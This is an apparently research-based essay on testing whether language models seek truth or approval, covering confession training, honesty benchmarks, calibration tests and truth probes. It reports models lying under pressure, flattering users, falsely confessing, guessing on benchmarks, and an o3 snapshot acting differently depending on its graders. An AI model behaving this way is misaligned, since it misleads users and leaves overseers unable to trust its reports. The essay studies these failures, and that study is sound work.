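Developers can also leave the reward for the answer unchanged and add another for admitting misbehaviour. In December 2025 OpenAI described training models to write a "confession" after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession was separate from the reward for the task, and the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

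The separation matters because a single combined reward can discourage admissions. Suppose an answer that hides a shortcut earns 1 point and one that admits it earns 0.4. Approval training will favour hiding it. But if the answer keeps its 1 point whatever the confession says, and an honest confession earns another point, the model scores highest by confessing. Under this scheme, ChatGPT might still have told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his case to OpenAI, but training would have rewarded it for confessing that it had no way to do so.

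In this example, the false answer still earns its reward, so confession training alone doesn't make the main answer more truthful. The training also needs a grader who can tell whether a confession is complete, which is easier when the confession is about a missing software tool than when it is about a subtle bias. *Split Personality Training* raises the concern that training the same weights to answer and to confess could make the model worse at its tasks. Its method instead puts the honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

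A model may also confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. Llama falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its replies, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A high confession rate can therefore reflect a readiness to accept blame, which is a familiar form of sycophancy.

A confession is also an output that earns a reward. The late snapshot of o3 studied by Højmark and colleagues kept or broke its promises depending on what it had learned about its graders. A model like that might confess fully as long as it expected someone to grade its confessions.

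## Testing for a concern for truth by behaviour

A model that seeks accuracy and a model that seeks approval give the same answers to a well-informed audience, because that audience approves of true answers. To tell them apart, a tester needs situations where the two aims lead to different choices. This is difficult because a choice depends on a model's beliefs as well as its aims. A chatbot that tells a user a mushroom is safe to eat may be 99% sure and concerned about the user's health, or 60% sure and trying to please.

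### Beliefs and aims that fit the same choices

Let p be a model's credence in a claim. If the model chooses in the way decision theory recommends, it values each act at

p × (value if the claim is true) + (1 − p) × (value if the claim is false)

and picks the act with the highest total. Now take a model with a credence of 0.6 and raise the credence to 0.9. At the same time, multiply all its values by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 in the case where the claim is true, and by 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the case where it is false. Every total stays the same, so the new model makes exactly the same choices as the old one. It is much more confident, but it gives six times as much relative weight to what happens if the claim is false.

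The statistician Leonard Savage found conditions under which choices do reveal beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024) summarise his theorem in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit only one set of credences and, apart from the choice of scale, only one set of values. But this result depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same whichever case turns out to be real, which excludes the second model in the example. Nobody knows whether a language model's aims satisfy that assumption.

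Keeling and Street also doubt that researchers can measure a model's credences independently and then infer its aims from them. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. One common method is to ask a question many times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most likely words. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2, although its weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using 1, the usual value in training. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the share of "yes" answers match the model's credence.

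### Whether stated probabilities guide choices

A more modest approach is to check whether a model's choices could be based on the probabilities it states. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks, without assuming anything about the models' preferences. In one conversation, they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

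If the stated probability is the credence that guides the diagnosis, it reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill. Among patients to whom it gives a probability of 30%, a model might diagnose the condition in half of those who turn out to have it, but in only a tenth of those who don't. Something the model noticed about these patients must then have affected its diagnoses without affecting the probability it stated.

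All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though many failed only mildly. Telling a statistical program whether the patient was really ill improved its predictions of the model's diagnosis by 0% to 23%, measured in log loss. GPT-5 did better when it reasoned for longer. On heart disease, for example, the program's improvement fell from 16% to 4%. Yamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the human subjects also failed a related consistency requirement.

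In part of the study, the researchers told a model that they would grade its probability by absolute distance from the truth, a rule that rewards exaggeration. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by about 6 percentage points, less than they varied when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed by 22 points, but they changed just as much when the announced rule was squared distance, which rewards honest reporting. So neither model seems to have been trying to improve its score under the announced rule. However, they may not have worked out how to, and the score had no real consequences.

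These tests can show that a stated probability isn't guiding a model's choices, but passing them doesn't show that it is. For example, an agent that states random numbers and chooses at random would pass the test that all 16 combinations failed.

### Changing the audience's opinion

A tester can check whether a model is seeking the user's approval by changing the user's opinion while keeping the evidence the same. A model that seeks accuracy should give a claim the same probability whether the user hopes it is true or false.

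Such tests are difficult because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. Suppose users who volunteer an opinion on some subject are right 60% of the time, and a model starts with a credence of 0.7. By Bayes' rule, its credence should rise to 0.78 if the user agrees and fall to 0.61 if the user disagrees. A gap of 17 points would then be reasonable, with no flattery involved. The tester can remove this reason for a gap by telling the model that the user chose a side by coin toss, or by having the user express a hope instead of a belief. The precaution matters because, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found, much of what looks like sycophancy comes from trusting unsupported testimony too much.

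A user's opinion can affect a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes experiments in which a user supported the wrong side of a two-sided question without giving a reason, and the wrong side was easier to argue for. The models were then less likely to mention the better but less obvious considerations on the other side. They may have thought of these considerations without writing them down, and the post describes its results as preliminary. But if the effect is real, a model can sincerely report its conclusion even when the user's opinion influenced which reasons it looked for.

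A model's factual answers can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of five models, found that their answers shifted with cues about identity that should have made no difference.

A model that passes the audience test isn't seeking the user's approval, at least on the questions tested, but it might still be seeking someone else's. For example, contradicting the user may be the best way to please the raters who trained the model, if they disliked flattery.

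### Stating a penalty for errors

On most benchmarks, a model that doesn't know an answer can expect a higher score if it guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular evaluations and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions, to make clear how confident a model should be before it answers.

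Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. With a credence of p, answering has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At a credence of 0.6 it loses 0.6 points on average, and at 0.9 it gains 0.6.

Varying the penalty is more informative than setting it once. Consider a well-calibrated model facing 100 questions, with a credence of 0.95 in 40 of its answers, 0.8 in 30 and 0.4 in 30:

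| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Questions it should answer | Expected score | Expected score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 74 | 74 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 38 | −4 |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 20 | −160 |

As the penalty for wrong answers rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and it should drop the ones it most often gets wrong. A model that always bluffs fails this test, as does one that has learned to decline a fixed share of questions. Passing shows that the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful and can act on that. It doesn't show that the model values accuracy for its own sake, since a model that cares only about points would also pass.

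#### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that lets models decline to answer. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

The rates of leading models differ widely. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the effort level. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

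The rate depends on what a model knows as well as on its willingness to guess, so these results don't establish that the Gemini models care more about being right. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its 100 answers. It answers every question and gets 10 wrong, so its rate is 100%, because it declined nothing. Another has a credence of 0.9 in 50 answers and 0.1 in the rest. It answers the first 50, gets 5 wrong and declines the others, for a rate of 5/55, or 9%. Both are perfectly calibrated and made the best choices under the net score, but the first has a far worse rate because it knew more.

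Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' table on both accuracy, with 79% right, and net score, with 67. The difference means that it got about 12% wrong, so its rate must be about 57%, almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%.

Combining the rate with accuracy can even penalise a right answer. In the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals correctly answers one of the questions it had refused, its accuracy rises by one point, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. Its index score gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination.

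The rate is more useful for comparing successive models from one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that fall must have come from Astra declining to answer more often rather than answering more questions correctly. Developers can evidently change the tendency to guess a great deal from one model to the next. Because the net score always uses the same penalty, it doesn't show whether a model would guess less if wrong answers were penalised more heavily.

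### Predicting changes of opinion

People who reason well often change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 and is about to read a report that will leave her at either 0.8 or 0.4. She should consider the two equally likely, so that the average is 0.6. If she expected to end up at 0.8, she would have reason to move there before opening the report. The credence you expect to have later should equal the one you have now, which statisticians call the martingale property.

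In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this property to look for models that argue themselves further into what they already believe. They recorded a model's belief at the start of its reasoning and again later, then fitted a line predicting the change from the starting belief. The score is the slope of that line. If the slope is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its belief will on average move 0.05 further upward on the first question than on the second.

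They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from an internet forum whose members invite counterarguments, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on the forum's opinions, which usually have no right answer to check against. Instructions to think critically barely helped, lowering the overall average slope from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasts, set-ups with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier losses.

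The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old. Another language model estimated how confident each passage sounded, and because many writers open cautiously and finish firmly, the slope may partly reflect style. Random errors in the estimates would have the opposite effect. If the first estimate happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. The true slopes could therefore be steeper than the reported ones.

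When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the slopes differed reliably from zero. Those estimates were noisier, but the result would make sense if the entrenchment comes from one-sided arguments.

A model that passes this test isn't drifting toward its own starting point, but it may not be learning anything, because a model that never changes its mind also has a slope of exactly zero. Passing therefore shows little unless the model also changes its view when it receives good evidence.

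The same property offers a partial answer to Keeling and Street. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines how a model's predictions change as it answers the same question repeatedly. If the martingale property holds, the predictions settle to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. If they drift, it is unclear which prediction would be the model's credence.

### Selling information

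So far a model could pass every test without making any effort to find out more. To test for that effort, someone can offer it information at a price. With a credence of p, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). A perfect test of the claim would reduce that to zero, so a model that wants accurate credences should value the test at p(1 − p). At a credence of 0.5, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0. An imperfect test is worth less:

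| Credence | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A model that cares about truth should give up the most to learn an answer when it is least sure of it, and the amount should not depend on whether the answer is likely to be welcome. It has to give up something it could otherwise use, such as searches from a fixed allowance that it needs for another task.

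The test should use a question whose answer affects no decision or grade, such as whether the number of trees in Muir Woods is even. The investor, who wants accurate beliefs only to make money, would pay nothing to find out, but the scientist might pay something. A model that seeks a high score should behave like the investor if it believes that nobody will grade its answer.

Many models have been trained to use search tools and may search out of habit. A tester can check for this by offering a useful report and a useless one at the same price, where the useless one might just repeat what the model has already read. A model acting out of habit would buy both.

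Refusing to buy a test is harder to interpret, because a model that is already 99% confident has almost nothing to gain from one, even if it wants very much to be accurate. Yamin and colleagues mention this ambiguity in medical models that fail to ask for information they need, since overconfidence could explain the failure. The tester should therefore measure the model's confidence in a separate conversation before offering it a test.

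*Wrong with Confidence* provides some evidence from a case where models could get the information they needed just by asking. The researchers removed a necessary detail from factual questions, as in "Where was she born?" when nothing indicates who "she" is. The five models tested asked for the missing detail in about a third of cases. In the rest they guessed, and these guesses were wrong more often than their answers to the complete questions. The wrong guesses were no more likely than other wrong answers to contain a hedge, and the models stated which person or thing they had assumed in only a handful of answers.

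A person who wanted the right answer would normally have asked. The models may have failed to notice that anything was missing, or they may have noticed and answered anyway, as they would on a test that gives no credit for asking questions. Either way, they did not usually seek the information they needed.

### Honesty under pressure

All these tests rely at some point on what a model says, so it matters whether models say what they believe. The MASK benchmark was designed to measure this separately from accuracy, by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

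*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having over 1,500 examples in six categories. In some, the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. In others, the model has already stated a falsehood and has to decide whether to stand by it. Other examples require the model to make up statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains false claims. These last categories are less clearly tests of lying. A copywriter who finishes a client's misleading draft is helping with a deception, but isn't necessarily asserting the claims in it.

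When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that models lied in 20% to 60% of cases. Telling the models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12%. Scores then rose quickly. *Smarter Models Lie Less* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, another 2025 model, avoided lying 95% of the time, which leaves the benchmark little room to distinguish better models. The post also finds that more capable models tend to lie less, whereas Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were, if anything, less honest.

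The post objects to the public leaderboard's score, which is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie. Evasive answers count in a model's favour, as do cases where its answers to the neutral questions are too inconsistent to reveal a belief. A model that told the truth 50 times, dodged the question 45 times and lied 5 times would score 95%. One would need to know how often a model told the truth to say that it had become more honest.

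A perfect score for honesty wouldn't show how the model arrived at its beliefs. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives the example of a chatbot asked in 1543 whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes round the sun. The chatbot has learned from church texts, believes that the Pope's announcements settle the matter and answers no. It would pass MASK because its answer is honest, but it hasn't considered the astronomical evidence.

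### Why passing is not proof

Developers can train models on tests like these, which makes passing much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model seeks accuracy rather than approval. An accuracy-seeking model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and an approval-seeking model would pass it 20% of the time. If the model passes, their estimate that it seeks accuracy should rise from 20% to 54%. But if training has taught approval-seeking models to pass 95% of the time too, their estimate should stay at 20%.

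A model might also have acquired a real concern for accuracy by practising on tests of it, like the scientist praised for her curiosity as a child. But the test can no longer distinguish such a model from one that has only learned what to do when a prompt mentions a penalty of 3 points. Testers would have to look at situations that don't resemble the training.

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. A model as sensitive to its graders as the late snapshot of o3 could pass every test here if it believed that graders reward a concern for truth, and then behave differently when it thought nobody was grading. Telling the model that nobody will grade its answer helps only if the model believes it.

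The third possibility is imitation. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, who say that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Careful doctors and scientists have written a great deal about when to hedge, when to ask and when to order another test. A model could reproduce this without keeping track of its own chances of being right.

Imitating careful people should fail where a model's abilities differ from theirs. Careful people don't hedge when they count the letters in a word, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1. A model that imitates a careful person would state its count with full confidence, while one that keeps track of its own reliability would be less sure or would spell the word out first. Newer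 models have different weak spots, which a tester could look for.

### Results that would be harder to explain away

The tests are more convincing if a single credence explains all the results. Suppose a model says in a neutral conversation that it is 80% sure of an answer. If this is the credence it acts on, it should give the answer when a mistake costs 3 points and withhold it when a mistake costs 9. It should also pay up to 0.16 for a perfect test:

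| Stated credence | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 3 | Mistake costs 9 | Most it should pay for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Answer | Decline | Decline | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | Answer | Answer | Decline | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | Answer | Answer | Answer | 0.05 |

Someone who doubts that a model cares about truth can always explain one of these columns by attributing other aims to the model. To explain all of them, across hundreds of questions and in conversations that don't refer to one another, they would need a much more contrived set of aims. A model that uses accurate credences to earn points could also produce this pattern, so the price test should include questions that nobody will grade.

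If a model ignores a user's coin-toss opinion and also revises its answer when a reliable source contradicts it, that would count against two rival explanations, stubbornness and gullibility. A stubborn model can do only the first, and a gullible model only the second. In the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did well on only one side of a similar comparison.

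Another sign that a model cares about truth would be that it seeks the truth even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose it has given an answer that pleased the user and earned full marks, and later finds a hint that the answer was wrong. If it used some of its remaining searches to check, and then told the user about the mistake, it would be giving up resources and approval for no obvious gain. If developers had rewarded confessions, the admission would be weak evidence, but the decision to check would still be informative.

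A general concern for truth should improve many kinds of behaviour together. The experiments in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* have so far shown little sign of this. The researchers trained models to do better on one measure, such as consistency or forecasting accuracy, and then tested them on others. About half the time, the training made no difference or made the results worse. Across different sets of instructions, models' skill at forecasting events was unrelated to their skill at judging research papers. Separate habits explain these results better than a single concern for truth does.

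## Looking for a concern for truth inside the model

A model's choices depend on both its credences and its aims, so reading the credences directly would make the aims easier to infer. Economists get people to reveal their credences by paying them according to a strictly proper scoring rule. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read every number a model computes, change any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

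### How a probe works

As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. A token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. To train a probe, researchers run the model on thousands of statements labelled true or false, record the last token's activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers alone.

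The simplest kind, a linear probe, outputs

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are two activations, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), then w·h is 2.5 and the probe outputs 0.92. If "Paris is in Peru" produces (0.2, 1.4), then w·h is −1 and the output is 0.27.

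The weights define a direction, and the output rises as the activations move along it. Researchers can also push the activations in that direction while the model is running, called steering, to see whether its answers change.

If a probe does well on new statements, the activations must contain information that separates the true statements in the test from the false ones. But that information may not be about truth, and the model may not use it.

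### Two early methods

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta, and their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. Then they tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

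| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training on other negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would get about 50% right. In the last row, the probes did little better than that, even though their training data included the plain version of every test sentence, as well as negated sentences about the other subject. They had learned to detect something that matched truth only in the kind of sentence they were trained on.

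Collin Burns and his co-authors had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements, one of which is the negation of the other. Let p be the probe's output for the plain statement and n its output for the negation. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- Consistency loss: (1 − p − n)²
- Confidence loss: the square of p or n, whichever is smaller

The consistency loss is zero when the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as credences should. Without the confidence loss, the probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement.

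| p | n | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The confidence loss isn't a proper scoring rule. It pushes the probe toward 0 and 1 even if the model's own credence is 0.6, so at best the method shows which statements a model accepts.

Burns and his co-authors reported accuracies often above 80%, but only 62% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that was built like today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA, the probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned only to recognise negation. They gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01. These scores satisfy both losses almost perfectly without any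 information about truth.

### Properties that resemble truth

Better data can fix a particular failure. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later researchers explained the trouble with negation by finding that two directions, not one, carry information about truth. But Levinstein and Herrmann also object on grounds that don't depend on any one experiment.

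Researchers labeling a training set have to choose statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Nearly all the true statements are therefore also commonly believed, so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" fits the labels as well as one that detects truth. If some labels are wrong, the first probe may even fit them better. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is a popular simplification.

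Dropping the labels doesn't help, because many properties besides truth satisfy the same consistency rules. If "true and commonly believed" has a probability of 0.2 for some statement, "false or not commonly believed" has a probability of 0.8. A probe that outputs the first probability for the statement and the second for its negation has no consistency loss. The simpler property "most people believe this" also fits, since it is near 1 for the claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds and near 0 for the denial.

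Researchers can rule out that a probe is detecting popularity by testing it on settled facts that most people get wrong. "Accepted by scientists", also on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, is harder to rule out because the people who write the labels rely on scientists. Truth and acceptance by scientists differ mainly on questions that scientists have not yet answered correctly, and nobody can supply the right labels for those.

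### The uncle's advice

Even a probe that identifies truths perfectly may not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is reliably wrong. If the uncle is wrong about 90 companies out of 100, the forecasts are right about those 90. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly.

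A probe is trained to make its own outputs accurate, and it will use any information in the activations that helps, in whatever way helps, so an output of 0.9 is not necessarily the model's credence. To count as the model's belief, the representation the probe reads also has to guide what the model does.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief. Each comes in degrees.

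| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Score them on settled questions |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together and survive rewording | Compare a statement with its negation, its paraphrases and combinations such as "A and B" |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | Train a probe on some subjects and test it on others |
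| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Change the representation and see whether the output changes as a new belief would predict |

They require accuracy because we credit a model with beliefs to explain why it does well, and false beliefs wouldn't explain that. This requirement would be unfair to a model trained only on second-century astronomy, and they concede that it may be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs are reasonable. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, a model's credence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and its credence that the number is odd should add up to 1, whichever is true.

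Uniformity mainly helps researchers. If the same direction represents truth in geography, chemistry and medicine, they have some reason to trust it on a question nobody has settled. A model could also track truth differently in each subject, in which case it would have beliefs of a sort but no single representation of truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation.

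### How well models meet the criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained probes on the model's main stream of activations and on single attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy but were only moderately coherent. Probes trained on varied data found consistent truth directions across subjects, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

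Ying and colleagues examined uniformity in more detail, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, and added descriptions of ethical and unethical conduct. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where chance is 0.5. Probes reached more than 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and also did well on the other four.

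Probes trained on ordinary statements failed on sycophantic answers. The researchers asked the model a science question neutrally, then asked it again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured an answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 at separating cases where the model changed its answer to agree from cases where it kept its answer. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every set, so some direction separates honest from dishonest answers in all of them, but a probe trained on the obvious examples won't necessarily find it.

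It is also unclear whether the model uses that general direction. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one subject, the odds of the right answer against a wrong one rose by about 5% on average. Steering it along a general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from facts. Still, the result suggests that the direction that best detects truth across subjects may not be one the model uses. It may be a blend of several narrower directions, and perhaps only the narrower ones affect what the model writes.

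In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied how a model uses its beliefs while reasoning toward an answer. They gave it a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and let it reason before answering. At each step they copied its activations into a separate run of the same model and checked whether the output mentioned Paris or New York. The more often an answer appeared, the more dominant they considered it. Merely asserting the false answer cut the true answer's lead from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma 3 27B the lead fell from 0.45 to −0.35, which means the false answer became dominant.

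They then strengthened whichever answer the model had not chosen. This moved the model's preference in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same. The measure also detects how prominent an idea is, but a novelist can think constantly about New York without believing that it is the capital of France. The experiment is therefore better evidence that internal states drive answers than that those states are judgements of truth.

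### Implanted beliefs

If a model has beliefs, we should be able to give it a false one and see how far the belief spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried three methods: stating the falsehood in the prompt, editing the weights associated with particular facts, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true.

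One falsehood was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns as well.

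Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. The prompted model used the falsehood in its work but often gave it up under pressure. The model trained on documents usually applied the falsehood and defended it, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. More time to think didn't correct the falsehood either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in the same way, considered the common advice to bake at 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

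Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for the prompted model, even though that model readily stopped defending the claims in an argument. A probe classifying a claim as true is therefore poor evidence that the model firmly believes it.

A stricter test used probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the recent events and three of the five earlier ones, which were the most plausible. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed.

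Very implausible beliefs were less stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The coherence criterion is meant to exclude cases like this, where it is hard to say what the model believes.

These experiments show that a model can have something much like a belief that is completely false and affects much of what it does. A model could care about truth and still hold such a belief, just as the second-century astronomer was mistaken about the sun, but holding it firmly is no evidence that the model cares about truth.

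### Why a belief is not a concern

Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model that wants to tell the truth and a model that wants to deceive. Suppose three shop assistants each represent whether a vacuum cleaner has the filter a customer needs, and a researcher can switch that representation from "has it" to "lacks it". The customer asks whether the filter is there:

| Assistant's aim | Answer if it represents "has it" | Answer if it represents "lacks it" |
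|---|---|---|
| To inform | Yes | No |
| To make a sale | Yes | "It should meet your needs" |
| To mislead | No | Yes |

Switching the representation changes all three answers, so all three assistants pass the test for use. The steering experiments described above would distinguish them only if the researchers also checked which way the answers changed when the truth was unwelcome. Even the informative assistant might still do its job well without any interest in finding out more.

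Some philosophers doubt that researchers should look for a concern for truth inside a model at all. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method, and that work on a model's internals needs a basis in behaviour. They are right that a direction in a network doesn't come labelled as a belief or a desire. The assistants differ only in how their answers depend on what they represent, and nobody could see that by studying the representation alone. But different combinations of beliefs and aims can explain the same behaviour. Experiments that change an internal state and observe the behaviour therefore have an advantage over studying either alone, because they can vary a model's beliefs while holding its aims fixed, or the reverse.

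### When truth and approval conflict

To test for concern, researchers could add steering to the behavioural test that varies what the user hopes to hear. If the model cares about accuracy, its answer should change when they steer its representation of the truth, but not when they change the user's hopes.

The evidence so far is mixed on what happens inside a model when it gives in to a user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments by Wang and co-authors in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Wang's team traced this to the late layers, where the models seemed to override facts they had learned. That sounds like flattery, because the truth is available to the model but something else determines its answer.

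Shapira, Cheng and Orgad think that much factual sycophancy comes from trusting weak testimony too much, and they looked for the weights responsible. Using 512 examples of Llama 3.1 8B giving in to a user, they estimated which of its billions of weights contributed most and set 1,000 of them to zero. The model gave in less often, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and its reading, recall and coding hardly changed. But it also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources when its own answer was wrong. The same thing happened with Qwen2.5 7B.

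When they repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and deference to reliable sources only partly rely on the same weights. The weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or approval of a user's moral views, where a desire to please may play a larger part.

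On this account, a model that agrees with a user may have changed its credence, in which case its answer is sincere. The low scores that Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic answers fit that quite well. If the model still represented its new answer as false, a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods should have given it a higher score. But Ying and colleagues interpret these answers as lies that the model represents differently from other lies. The probe they trained on sycophantic answers did separate them from the honest ones, so the model's activations differ between the two. The difference could be awareness of lying, or it could just be the user's disagreement with the answer the model was inclined to give.

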